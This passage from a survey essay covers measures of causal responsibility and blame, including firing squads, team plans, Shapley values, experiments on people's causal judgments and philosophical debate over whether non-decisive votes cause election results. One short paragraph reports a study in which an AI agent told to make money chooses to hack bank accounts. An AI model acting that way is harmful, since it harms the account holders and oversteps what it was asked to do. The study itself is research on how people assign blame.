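If one of Mr. B's voters thinks 6–5 and 11–0 are equally likely, her degree of blame for his victory is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/6 = 7/12, whatever the actual result.

Their best-known example, which they credit to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets and the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets is the only cause of the death and has degree of responsibility 1, while the other nine have 0. But if each man thinks he has a one in ten chance of holding the live rifle, each has degree of blame 1/10.

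Ten marksmen who know that all ten rifles are live also have a degree of blame of 1/10 each, but for a different reason than when only one rifle is live. With one live rifle, each man has a one in ten chance of being the only killer. With ten, each is certain to put a fatal bullet into the prisoner, and his degree of blame is low because nine others will do the same. Most people would probably not consider the marksmen equally blameworthy in the two cases, even though their degree of blame is the same.

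An agent's degree of blame can also be 0 when his degree of responsibility is 1. This happens if a marksman is sure that his rifle holds blanks but it holds the live bullets. We may not want to excuse him if he could easily have checked. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor should have known, since the danger is well documented. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and a court has to decide which one to use.

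### Blame in teams

Alechina and colleagues apply these measures to plans that assign tasks to each agent. If a plan needs every task and several agents fail to do theirs, the failure is overdetermined, because any one omission would have been enough to cause it. When *n* tasks are left undone, the *n* omissions form a conjunctive cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/*n*. An agent may control several of these omissions, so its degree is *m*/*k*, where *m* is the number of events in the cause that it controls.

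Alechina and colleagues give the example of a road upgrade. One contractor has to prepare the site, a second then lays cables, and the first then surfaces the road. None of this happens. The first contractor failed at both of its tasks, but the second never had the chance to start, so we can't tell whether it would have laid the cables. If it would have, the first contractor's two omissions are the whole cause and its degree of responsibility is 2/2 = 1. If it wouldn't have, there are three omissions, so the first contractor's degree is 2/3 and the second's is 1/3. If we think the two possibilities equally likely, the second contractor's degree of blame is 1/6. Alechina and colleagues suggest assuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence against it, which would make the second contractor's blame 0.

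These measures cover what each agent did but omit what the group could have arranged. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) show why this matters with the example of a hundred fishermen who share a lake. The fish die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Every fisherman expects at least ten others to do so, decides that his own restraint would be pointless, and overfishes.

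They start from a measure by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In slightly simplified form, it compares what the agent did with an alternative:

*δ* × (*K* − *c*)/*K*

Here *δ* is how much more likely the agent thought the outcome was if it took its action rather than the alternative, *c* is the extra cost of the alternative, and *K* is a constant larger than any of the costs. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. For each fisherman, both *δ* and blameworthiness are close to 0. We can't object that his beliefs were unreasonable, because he correctly predicted what the others would do. By comparison, his degree of responsibility is 1/91, since 91 fishermen would have had to hold back to save the fish.

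Friedenberg and Halpern therefore apply the same formula to groups. They ask how far the fishermen could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and how hard that would have been. The group bears little blame if no two of them speak the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

To divide the group's blame among its members they use the Shapley value, which the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 is the only method that meets three conditions:

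- *Efficiency.* The members' blame adds up to the blame of the whole group.
- *Symmetry.* Renaming the agents makes no difference.
- *Strong monotonicity.* If an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one scenario as in another, it gets at least as much blame in the first.

If the fishermen are all alike and the group's blame is 1, each gets 1/100. That is still close to 0, which was the original complaint, but together the fishermen now bear the blame for the whole disaster.

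Efficiency is the condition most open to doubt. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that one can't always divide a group's responsibility among its members, just as one can't say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that he would probably reject the condition.

Their other example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill and gets only two. One of the five opponents thought each other member had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought members could raise these chances by pressuring one another, though doing so carried some burden. Given her beliefs, the committee's blame for the bill's failure is 0.390 and her own is 0.073. If changing her own vote had been a quarter as burdensome for her, her blame would have been 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted for the bill still gets 0.022, presumably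 because she could have pressed the others harder. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for each of the five opponents and 0 for the supporters.

### Does an extra shooter dilute responsibility?

Suppose two shooters are about to fire shots that would each be fatal, and a third decides to join them. Each of the original two now has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 instead of 1/2, although neither has done anything differently and the victim still dies. With a hundred shooters, the degree is 1/100. If the degree measures how guilty each shooter is, people who want to kill someone can reduce their guilt by having more people shoot.

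Chockler and Halpern don't intend degree of responsibility to measure guilt. They say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions open to the agent, both of which matter to moral responsibility. One use they have in mind is measuring how well a system tolerates faults. In Chockler's example, a specification requires a system to eventually grant every request, and the system grants one request three times. Each grant has degree 1/3, so an engineer can infer that the system would still meet the specification if any two failed. A fourth grant would make each of the others less critical, so for this use the degree should fall.

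The degree of responsibility also falls only when an added shooter is redundant. If killing the man takes a hundred bullets and a hundred shooters fire one each, each shooter has degree 1. But each shooter's Shapley value falls to 1/100 whether or not all the shooters are needed.

A killer cannot dilute his responsibility by recruiting others. Suppose he persuades 99 people to shoot alongside him, none of whom would have fired otherwise. The victim would have lived if the killer had neither recruited them nor fired, but neither change alone would have been enough. His recruiting and his shot form a conjunctive cause with two members, so his shot has degree 1/2 rather than 1/100. If we also apply the rule for team plans, his own degree is 2/2 = 1 because he controls both members. Each recruit's degree is only 1/100.

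So the objection is strongest when people join in independently. Measuring blame instead of responsibility helps if the shooter doesn't expect the others, because a man who thinks he is shooting alone has degree of blame 1 however many others fired. But if he wrongly expects 99 others to shoot, his blame is 1/100 even though he killed the man by himself. We can correct for this by using the beliefs he should have had instead of his actual ones. This correction doesn't help with the fishermen, because they were right about what everyone else would do.

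## What do people judge in such cases?

Whether "causing" an outcome means making a difference to it or contributing to it depends partly on how people use the word. Psychologists have tested this with votes, team games and games of chance. Participants usually rate how much an event caused an outcome instead of answering yes or no, which seems reasonable. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) review a large body of psychological research and argue that people think of causation in degrees.

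### Rating two events together

Earlier experiments of this kind asked about one contributor at a time, so they couldn't show whether people think of redundant contributors as a joint cause. In *Plural causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) also asked about pairs. In their first experiment, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. The chance of a coloured ball is 5% in one urn, 50% in another and 95% in the third. Participants played ten rounds and then watched a player called John draw three coloured balls, one more than he needed. They rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that John won because of each ball, each pair and finally all three. The analysis covers 356 people.

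John's win has the same structure as a 3–0 vote under majority rule. Each ball is a cause under the original and updated definitions, while under the modified definition each pair is a cause and each ball is part of a cause. On the whole, participants agreed more with statements about pairs than about single balls, as the modified definition would suggest. They also gave single balls lower ratings if they had rated the pairs first.

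But Konuk and colleagues offer a simpler account, that naming more balls describes what happened more fully. This would also explain why participants liked the explanations that named the most balls. None of the three definitions counts all three balls together as a cause, because John didn't need all three.

The ratings show that people did not judge each ball separately and then add or average the results. Of the single balls, the one from the 50% urn scored highest, and the 5% and 95% balls scored about the same. Adding or averaging would therefore have given the 50% ball about the same score whether it was paired with the 5% ball or the 95% ball, but it scored clearly higher with the 95% ball.

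People seem to rate each pair by how closely it correlates with winning. Given the odds, 95% of all wins include coloured balls from both the 50% and 95% urns, and only 5% include coloured balls from both the 5% and 50% urns. Konuk and colleagues explain the ratings with an *effect-size model*, in which people imagine many ways the round could have gone and judge a cause by its correlation with the outcome. They apply the model to a pair by treating "both balls were coloured" as a single event. The fit isn't perfect, since participants rated the 5% and 50% pair slightly above the 5% and 95% pair, and the model predicts the reverse.

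### Two purple balls or two yellow ones

In the first experiment, two balls out of three are enough, so any two are both a minimal sufficient set and a conjunctive cause. The results therefore can't show which kind of group people have in mind. The second experiment, with 311 people, distinguishes between the two kinds. Urns A and B contain some purple balls, urns C and D contain some yellow ones, and the rest of the balls are white. The player wins with two purple balls or two yellow ones.

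Suppose John draws a coloured ball from each of the four urns. Two balls of the same colour are enough for him to win, so each same-colour pair is a minimal sufficient set. To stop him from winning, we would have to remove one ball of each colour, so the conjunctive causes under the modified definition are the mixed pairs, such as A and C. Participants rated the same-colour pairs much higher on average, at 7.02 against 4.90 for the mixed pairs.

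The table compares all four rounds that participants saw. Semicolons separate one cause or set from the next.

| John's draw | Causes under the modified definition | Minimal sufficient sets | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four coloured; he wins | each mixed pair | A and B; C and D | same-colour pairs 7.02, mixed pairs 4.90 |
| A, B and D coloured; he wins | A; B | A and B | A and B together near the maximum |
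| All four white; he loses | A and B; C and D | each mixed pair | same-colour pairs 6.37, mixed pairs 6.19, groups of three 7.37 |
| A, B and D white; he loses | D; A and B | A and D; B and D | all three together above the pairs |

In both winning rounds, people favoured the minimal sufficient sets. This is strong evidence that "he won because of these two balls" doesn't ordinarily mean that the two balls form a conjunctive cause. Adding a variable for whether each colour is complete wouldn't change the modified definition's verdict on the first round, because both variables would actually be 1 and we could hold them only at that value. However, Konuk and colleagues note that participants may have preferred balls of the same colour just because they look alike.

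The second round is also evidence against the original definition. The yellow ball from D did nothing for John, because he drew a white ball from C. The original definition still counts it as a cause, for the same reason that it counted loading a gun that nobody fired, but the updated and modified definitions don't. More than half of the 311 participants (171) gave this ball the lowest possible rating. 260 participants gave the highest possible rating to A and B together, a pair that AC3 excludes because each ball is already a but-for cause.

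The losing rounds are harder to explain. When all four balls were white, participants didn't rate same-colour and mixed pairs significantly differently, and they rated groups of three higher still. Neither conjunctive causes nor minimal sufficient sets predict this. Participants seem to have judged the draws as if losing required a white ball from every urn, although they knew the rules.

Konuk and colleagues compare this to how people use the sentence "The boys didn't do their homework". It usually means that none of them did, even though "the boys did their homework" would be false if just one boy hadn't. When they added this tendency to the effect-size model, its correlation with the ratings in the all-white round rose from −0.38 to 0.82. However, they fitted the strength of the tendency to the same experiment, so the explanation still needs a separate test.

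In *Making a positive difference*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) studied how critical people think each member is to a group's performance. According to Konuk and colleagues, those judgments follow a member's contribution to success more closely than their contribution to failure.

### From a group to its members

Ratings of the four-ball win suggest that people who accept a group as a cause accept each member only weakly. The same-colour pairs averaged 7.02, but the two highest-rated single balls averaged 5.31 and 5.19, close to the midpoint of the scale. However, the statements were about why John won. Someone can think that a purple ball contributed without thinking that it explains the win, so these ratings don't show that people deny that each ball was a cause.

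In *Actual Causation and Compositionality*, Livengood and Sytsma (2020) tested a similar principle about chains of events. According to this principle, if one event causes another through intermediate steps, each step is an effect of the first event and a cause of the last. In one of their stories, a man shoots his father. Participants tended to agree that the man caused the death but not that the gun's hammer or the gunpowder did, so their answers conflicted with the principle.

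However, the choice of questions seems to matter. When 52 non-native speakers of English rated 28 statements covering every link in this story, most strongly agreed with every one, including that the exploding gunpowder caused the death. Bauer and Kornmesser (2023) report further experiments in favour of the principle in *Poisoned Babies, Shot Fathers, and Ruined Experiments*. It would therefore be a mistake to read too much into a low rating for a single contributor. The participants who rated John's single balls lower did so after rating the pairs, although they had seen the same draw as everyone else.

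### How decisive was each contributor?

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real case with the same structure as the two-shooter example. Three police marksmen shot an armed barrister during a siege in London. The pathologist found wounds to his brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him by itself, and listed all three as causes of death. This verdict agrees with the older definitions, and with the modified one if we read "part of a cause" as "cause".

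Experiments on voting support the idea behind the degree of responsibility. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015) used 170 committee votes and found that people hold a voter more responsible the closer that voter's vote was to being decisive. People also hold a voter more responsible for an unexpected vote, such as one against the voter's own party.

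Langenhoff, Wiegmann, Halpern and colleagues (2021) looked at decisiveness more closely in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*. In their first experiment, 40 people read about 27 votes in five-member committees and rated, from 0 to 100, how important one member's vote was for the outcome. The table shows four of these votes. In each, the member voted for a policy that passed.

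| Votes in favour | Votes required | Member's party supports the policy | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Importance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | yes | 1 | 1/5 | second highest |
| 5 | 1 | yes | 1/5 | 1/5 | lowest |
| 2 | 1 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 | third highest |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 1 | highest |

The first two votes test decisiveness most directly, because they differ only in the number of votes required. Participants rated the member's vote more than 30 points higher when the policy needed all five votes than when it needed one. The Shapley value doesn't capture this difference.

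But the degree of responsibility doesn't fully explain the ratings either. It is 1 for both a lone supporter and one of five necessary supporters, yet participants rated the lone supporter's vote 22 points higher. Langenhoff and colleagues conclude that people also consider how many others contributed. The lone supporter also went against his party, however, which may explain part of the gap.

Bystanders are another example of the effect of numbers. If nobody helps the victim of an emergency, each bystander's failure to help is a but-for cause of the harm, because help from any one of them would have been enough. Each bystander has a degree of responsibility of 1 however large the crowd is, but people tend to feel less responsible as the crowd grows.

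Lagnado and colleagues conclude from their experiments that people are willing to hold several contributors fully responsible for the same outcome, rather than dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among them. Their own model combines how decisive each person's action was with how important that person seemed to the outcome before anyone acted.

People also seem to consider more than the smallest number of changes that would have made someone decisive. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, ran three experiments on teams in which some members were complements, who both had to succeed, and others were substitutes, only one of whom had to succeed. Participants blamed a member who failed more for the team's loss if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. Zultan and colleagues explain this by the number of different ways the member could have become decisive.

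In the later experiments by Langenhoff and colleagues, people relied more on a vote's importance when judging how responsible the voter was, and more on how surprising the vote was when judging whether the voter acted wrongly. So a killer whose accomplices' shots would have been enough may seem less responsible for the death, even though his act seems almost as wrong.

### Expected and unexpected contributors

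Two contributors can be equally redundant and still seem unequal as causes. Quillien and Barlev (2022), in *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, give the example of Bob, who finds history easy and mathematics hard. He passes both exams and graduates. If he had to pass both, people tend to say he graduated because he passed mathematics, the surprising result. If he only needed to pass one, they tend to say he graduated because he passed history.

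*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) predicted this reversal from a formal measure of causal strength and confirmed it in two studies. The paper calls it "abnormal deflation", because people judge an unusual event to be less of a cause when either event would have been enough. Other researchers have since replicated it many times.

The effect-size model gives the same result. Suppose that Bob has a 90% chance of passing history and a 30% chance of passing mathematics, independently of each other. The correlations with graduating are then:

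| Rule | Passing history | Passing mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| He must pass both | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Either is enough | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Suppose a student usually passes history. If he must pass both history and mathematics to graduate, graduating usually depends on mathematics, but if either is enough, he rarely needs mathematics.

Halpern's use of normality explains only half of this pattern. He ranks a candidate cause higher when its witness is more normal. When Bob needs to pass both exams, the witness for mathematics is that he fails mathematics and passes history. This is more normal than the reverse, so mathematics ranks higher, as it does in people's judgments. But when passing either exam is enough, the witness for each is that he fails both, so the two exams rank equally, although people favor history as the cause.

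The reversal doesn't extend to every overdetermined outcome. When John won with four coloured balls, participants gave more credit to the balls that he had been less likely to draw. He had more balls than he needed, but no single ball was enough, since each had to be paired with another of the same colour. So the reversal seems to depend on whether a contributor could have produced the outcome alone.

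### Which states elected Biden?

Quillien and Barlev tested several formal measures on the 2020 American presidential election. On 29 November, they showed 207 politically informed Americans a map of the results. For each of the 26 states that Joe Biden had won, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that he won the presidency because he won that state.

California was the only state without which Biden would have lost the presidency. It is therefore the only but-for cause among the states, and its degree of responsibility is 1. But participants rated Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin above it, although Wisconsin has less than a fifth of California's electoral votes.

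Quillien and Barlev applied the effect-size model using 120,000 simulated elections from the forecasts by FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*. Biden wins California in nearly all simulations, whether or not he becomes president, so its result correlates only modestly with the national outcome. In Georgia, where FiveThirtyEight gave him a 58% chance, the result varies much more and often decides the election.

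| Measure | Correlation with mean ratings across states |
|---|---|
| Effect-size model | 0.77 |
| Icard and colleagues' measure | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 0.36 |

The middle figures cover only 12 or 21 states, depending on the forecast, because Biden almost never lost the others in simulations where he lost the presidency. The effect-size model also did better on these smaller sets of states. The correlation for the degree of responsibility was not statistically significant.

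This is consistent with the committee experiments, where closeness to being decisive predicted people's judgments well, because those experiments varied the margin and the number of votes required. Here the margin was the same for every state. The degree of responsibility is worse at picking out the most important contributors to a single result, because it doesn't depend on which contributions were in doubt.

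The participants may have been repeating what they had heard about swing states. Quillien and Barlev accept that news coverage could have shaped people's beliefs about which states were uncertain, but argue that this doesn't explain why uncertainty should count for more than electoral votes. Political loyalty doesn't seem to explain the ranking either. The 29 Trump voters gave lower ratings overall than the 158 Biden voters, but the two groups' ratings of the states correlated at 0.97.

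### More contributors and other kinds of agent

Even a good counterfactual model may stop matching people's judgments as the number of contributors grows. Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Causal judgments in complex situations*, tested one on collisions of up to 12 billiard balls. The model predicts causal judgments from two things, whether a ball affected whether the outcome occurred and whether it affected how the outcome came about. In complex collisions, its predictions about the first diverged from people's answers, while its predictions about the second still matched them. A model based only on the second predicted causal judgments almost as well as the full model. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may stop imagining alternatives and just follow the forces. If the same is true of a large firing squad, people may count every man whose bullet struck the victim as a cause,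 without working out how many would have had to hold fire for the victim to survive.

In *Causal language about social interactions*, Teo, Bergey and Gerstenberg (2026) studied the words people choose when one agent influences another. People describe removing a physical obstacle differently from giving information, even though both can help someone reach a goal. The model that best explained these choices combined counterfactual simulations with inferences about what the agents were thinking, which the structural equations for the two shooters don't include.

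People may also judge a human and an AI system differently when they play the same causal role. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) presents stories in which one agent instructs another, so neither is redundant as the two shooters are. When one agent told the other to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the other did it, participants saw the human as more of a cause and more to blame, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, and the agent who received it chose to hack banks, participants attributed more causation and blame to that agent, whether human or AI.

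## Does a vote that was not decisive help cause the result?

People often hold a voter partly responsible for a result that she couldn't have changed. The standard economic account of voting makes this look like a mistake. On this account, it is rational to vote only if

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *B* is what her candidate's victory is worth to the voter, *C* is the cost of voting, and *p* is the probability that her vote changes the winner. In a large election *p* is tiny. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, put it at no more than about 1 in 12,500 for an American presidential race that is too close to call. Ridge (2021), in *Voting for Less than the Best*, cites a far lower estimate for the 2008 race, about 1 in 60 million for the average voter and 1 in a billion in states that were safe for one candidate.

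The economic account assumes that a vote helps cause a victory only if the victory depends on it. This but-for test implies that no voter in a landslide helps cause the result, although the voters together plainly do. Brennan and Sayre-McCord imagine a German who voted for Hitler in July 1932 and points out that Hitler would have done just as well without her vote. She is almost certainly right, but few people would accept this as an excuse.

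To compare the alternatives, suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G 60–40, while 30 people who would have voted for Mr. G stay home. Which of these 130 people helped cause Mr. B's victory?

### Partial causes

Goldman (*Why Citizens Should Vote*, 1999) holds that all 60 of Mr. B's voters helped cause his victory. Adapting Mackie's INUS condition, he counts a vote as a partial cause of a victory if it belongs to any minimal sufficient set of votes. No set has priority over the others, so every vote for the winner qualifies, however large the margin.

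*A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox* (Mladenović and Vasić, 2024) describes Goldman's example of ten friends who push a car out of a snowbank when three could have done it. Goldman thinks each of the ten exerts some causal influence and deserves some thanks. One could reply that only the ten pushes together freed the car, but Goldman is unsure that the outcome depended even on all ten, because five other pushes might have occurred if those ten hadn't. A causal model avoids this doubt because we intervene to set particular pushes to 0. Under the modified definition, any eight of the ten pushes form a conjunctive cause, since two friends could not have moved the car.

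Goldman also compares votes to forces in a tug-of-war, with Mr. B's voters on one team and Mr. G's on the other. The 40 losing votes therefore counteract Mr. B's victory instead of helping to cause it. The 30 people who stayed home don't pull for either side. According to Ridge, Goldman doesn't count their abstentions as causes but still thinks these people are open to blame, because they could have voted against Mr. B.

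The comparison between votes and pulls fits the margin better than the victory. Each pull adds to the total force, and each vote for Mr. B adds one to his lead, but every vote is already a but-for cause of the exact margin. Winning is all-or-nothing, so his sixtieth vote doesn't make him more of a winner. The claim that each vote contributed to his winning rests on the sufficient sets.

Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, uses the NESS test to reach a similar verdict on the winning and losing voters, but also counts abstainers as causes if enough of them stayed home to have changed the result together. This restriction seems unnecessary under the test. Suppose only five people had stayed home. Fifty-two votes for Mr. B and two of the abstentions would guarantee his victory whatever the other 51 people did. If either abstention were removed from this set,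 a 52–52 tie would be possible. So each is a necessary element of a sufficient set, although all five abstainers together couldn't have stopped him.

### Votes that reach the threshold first

The political theorist Richard Tuck agrees that a vote can cause a victory without being decisive, but he doesn't think every vote for the winner does. His model is a roll call, in which people vote one at a time. Once a candidate has enough votes to win, later votes for him don't cause his victory. Tuck extends this to paper ballots. At some point in the count, the winner's pile reaches the number he needs, and the ballots in it at that point have elected him. In a recount, a different set of ballots may elect him.

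Brennan and Sayre-McCord illustrate the idea with a candidate who gets 6,000 of 9,999 votes. His opponent has 3,999, so 4,000 would have been enough, and each of his voters has a 4,000/6,000 = 2/3 chance of being among those who elected him. But if those 4,000 votes were counted first, 5,999 ballots would remain and the opponent could still win. The candidate is sure of victory only at 5,000 votes, which raises the chance to 5/6. The chance for Mr. B's voters also depends on the method. It is 41/60, or 68%, on the first calculation and 51/60, or 85%, on the second.

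Tuck's view is convincing for a roll call that stops at the threshold. Suppose a measure needs three votes from a committee of five, the first three members vote yes, and the chair never calls the fourth, who would also have voted yes. This is preemption, as when Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's. The modified definition gives the same result if the model includes a variable for whether the chair calls each member. If we hold "the fourth member is called" at its actual value of 0 and switch the first vote to no, the measure fails. Each of the first three votes is therefore a cause by itself, and the fourth member's willingness to vote yes is not part of any cause.

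Simultaneous ballots have no such order. In the draft paper *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, Berker (2025) imagines four committee members who raise their hands at the same moment, in full view. It is hard to believe that three of these votes passed the measure and the fourth did nothing. Paper ballots are counted in an order, but it usually reflects only how the officials learned the result. For the order to matter more, the election would have to end once the winner's pile was high enough, and anyone whose ballot was still in the box would not have voted at all.

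Goldman answers that elections treat votes as simultaneous by convention. The US House of Representatives finishes a roll call even when the outcome is clear, because officially no vote counts until everyone has voted. Nick accepts this but points out that it makes causation depend on electoral procedure. If one country declares a winner at the threshold and another waits for the last ballot, late votes could be causes in the second country but not in the first. Nick doesn't find this troubling, because the procedure is part of how votes produce a result. A late voter for a bad candidate also can't know that her ballot will come too late to matter, so we can still blame her for taking the risk.

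### Is being a cause a reason to vote?

Brennan and Sayre-McCord disagree with Goldman and Tuck about why people should vote. They accept that all the winning voters are, in an important sense, responsible for the result, but they deny that a high chance of being one of its causes is much of a reason to act.

Suppose a coast guard station has seven people on call and two boats. The large boat needs a crew of six and can save 140 people from a sinking ship. The small boat needs one and can save one person elsewhere. If a seventh person joins the large boat, she belongs to a group of six that would have been enough to crew it, so she counts as a cause of 140 rescues. Even if all seven divide the credit equally, her share is 20 lives, compared with one life if she takes the small boat. Someone seeking credit would therefore join the large boat, and the person elsewhere would drown. The but-for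 test correctly implies that she should take the small boat, because the other six can save the 140 without her.

This is a strong objection to using partial causation as a guide to action, but it doesn't show that the seventh crew member would contribute nothing to the rescue. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a blog post, similarly grants Goldman's causal claim but questions whether it matters morally.

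Brennan and Sayre-McCord think Goldman's view is appealing mainly because a voter puts her own agency behind a candidate. She is responsible for doing so whether or not he wins. This also applies to the 40 losing voters, although on Goldman's account they have no victory to be responsible for. If Mr. G was the worse candidate, they are responsible for supporting him and for the risk that he would win. The 30 abstainers did not put their agency behind anyone.

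They also doubt that feeling more responsible would make people more likely to vote. A voter who is unsure which candidate is better may prefer to stay home, since helping to elect the wrong one seems worse than abstaining.

### Responsibility without causing

Sartorio (2004) argues in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that someone can be responsible for an outcome she didn't cause. In her example, a chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They can't contact each other, but each knows what to do. Both keep reading their magazines instead, and the plant explodes. In a variant, a machine controls the second button, and the button jams.

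Sartorio argues as follows:

- The first worker is responsible for the explosion when both workers ignore their buttons. Otherwise each worker's wrongdoing would excuse the other's.
- When the second button jams, his failure to press his own doesn't cause the explosion, because pressing it would have been useless.
- What his failure causes can't depend on whether a person or a machine controls the other button.

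So when both workers ignore their buttons, his failure doesn't cause the explosion either, although he is responsible for it. Sartorio says the cause is that the workers didn't both press their buttons. Each worker shares responsibility for this fact, and so for the explosion it caused.

The explosion has the same equation as the shooting, since either worker's failure is enough. Sartorio's cause is a disjunction, like Swanson's "at least one of them fired", because it holds if at least one worker fails. Under the modified definition, the two failures together are instead a conjunctive cause. The first worker's failure is also part of a cause when the other button jams. This result agrees with Sartorio's second step if a cause must make a difference by itself, but contradicts it if every part of a cause is a cause.

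Sartorio warns that a looser standard would count almost anything as a cause. Suppose a plant in Argentina dies after she leaves her umbrella at home in Wisconsin. If Larry had been disposed to fly out and water the plant whenever she carried an umbrella, carrying one would have saved it. A model with a variable for Larry's disposition makes the missing umbrella part of a cause under the modified definition. Halpern's normality rule can exclude it, because such a disposition would be bizarre. But the rule can't exclude the worker's failure when the second button jams, because a working button is not abnormal.

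In Sartorio's own example, a bad candidate gets 30 votes, a good one gets 20, and 50 people who preferred the good one abstain. No single abstention caused the bad candidate's win, but the good candidate's failure to get 11 more votes from the abstainers did. Each abstainer is responsible for the result insofar as she shares responsibility for that failure. Likewise, the 30 people who stayed home when Mr. B won could share responsibility for Mr. G's failure to get 21 more votes.

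Her argument is about omissions, so it doesn't directly settle whether the 60 winning voters are causes. Ridge extends it to them, arguing that each vote helps make up a joint action that causes the victory, and that each voter is responsible for their part in that action even if their vote isn't a cause.

Ridge also shows that losing voters can become responsible in a three-way race. Suppose a candidate called Horrible wins, but would have lost if everyone who voted for Great had backed Acceptable. Acceptable's voters may blame Great's voters for the result. But Horrible would also have lost if Acceptable's voters had all backed Great, so the same reasoning applies to them. Ridge argues that Great's few supporters can each bear more of the blame only if a group's responsibility can be divided among its members.

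### Do votes cause a victory at all?

Berker argues that the whole debate has been about the wrong relation, because votes *ground* a candidate's victory rather than cause it. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, but no physical process carried the effect from him to her. His death made it the case that she was a widow without causing it, a relation philosophers call grounding. Similarly, facts about who is in a room and which hand each person uses ground the fact that most people there are right-handed.

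The but-for test is a poor test of grounding. If two people are in a room, each one's presence is enough to make it true that someone is there, even though it would still be true if one of them left. The second person's arrival also doesn't make the first only half responsible. So Berker sees nothing mysterious about a landslide. Any 51 of Mr. B's 60 votes are enough to give him a majority of the 100 cast. Each of his voters belongs to 51/60, or 85%, of these groups of 51, but Berker doesn't treat this percentage as a share of responsibility.

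The losing votes are harder to account for. Mr. B has a majority partly because of how many votes were cast, and each vote for Mr. G helps make that number 100, while an abstention doesn't. So it seems that Mr. G's voters helped elect Mr. B and that the people who stayed at home did not. Berker suggests two replies. We could treat the number of votes as a background condition instead of a ground, or we could accept the result but say that the act of voting contributed, not the choice of Mr. G. The first reply seems better, because a vote for Mr. G can only make it harder for Mr. B to win. Mr. B needed 51 of the 100 votes cast, but would have needed only 50 if 99 had been cast.

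Berker and Goldman also disagree about some winning votes. Suppose a measure passes if the committee's chair votes for it or if at least two members do. The chair and one other member vote yes. Goldman's account excludes the other member, because the chair's vote is enough by itself and a minimal set can't include both. The modified definition also excludes her, because switching the chair's vote would defeat the measure. Berker counts her vote because it helped satisfy the second condition. Berker and Goldman disagree in the same way about Jane, who gave a half dose of poison when Julie gave a full one.

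If winning simply consists in having the most votes, Berker's view also raises a problem for causal models of elections. The votes and the win are then logically related, and Halpern and Hitchcock advised against using separate variables for such events. We can avoid this by having the outcome variable record who takes office, which happens later and which the votes surely help cause. But we then still have to ask whether a redundant vote is one of the causes.

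### The landslide compared

Under the modified definition, any ten of Mr. B's votes form a conjunctive cause, because switching them would have produced a 50–50 tie. Each of his voters is therefore part of a cause. Mr. G's voters are not, as in the smaller elections. The abstainers are also parts of causes if the model lets them vote, because twenty of them could have forced a 60–60 tie, and two of them together with nine of Mr. B's voters could have forced a 51–51 tie.

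| Account | Winning voter | Losing voter | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Goldman | partial cause | counteracts the victory | abstention not a cause, but open to blame |
| Tuck | a cause if her vote helped reach the threshold | not a cause | not a cause |
| Nick | a cause | not a cause | a cause, if enough people abstained |
| Sartorio | not settled; responsible on Ridge's extension | not discussed | not a cause, but can be responsible |
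| Berker | partial ground, not a cause | perhaps a partial ground, by voting at all | neither |
| Modified definition | part of a cause | not part of a cause | part of a cause |

The table omits Brennan and Sayre-McCord because they don't base responsibility on an answer to the causal question. The modified definition gives nearly the same verdicts as Nick, apart from the word "part" and the condition on abstainers. It supports Tuck's division of the winning voters only if the procedure actually stops at the threshold.

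### Several decisive candidates

The French presidential election of 2002 raises the opposite problem of too many but-for causes, because Lionel Jospin would probably have survived the first round if any one of several rivals had withdrawn. Jean-Marie Le Pen took the second place in the runoff with 16.86% of the vote, ahead of Jospin with 16.18%. Lang lists five candidates of the left and centre who drew votes from Jospin, from Christiane Taubira with 2.32% to François Bayrou with 6.84%. If Le Pen's vote had stayed the same, a net gain of about three in ten of Taubira's voters, or one in ten of Bayrou's, would have put Jospin ahead of him.

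If each withdrawal would have had this effect, each candidacy is a cause by itself under the modified definition, with degree of responsibility 1. The same is true of Le Pen's candidacy, because Lang thinks the other far-right candidate would not have reached the runoff in his place. Lang says that Taubira's candidacy, the one most people blamed, kept the left out of the runoff, but does not say that it caused Jacques Chirac's victory, because nobody knows whether Jospin would have beaten Chirac.

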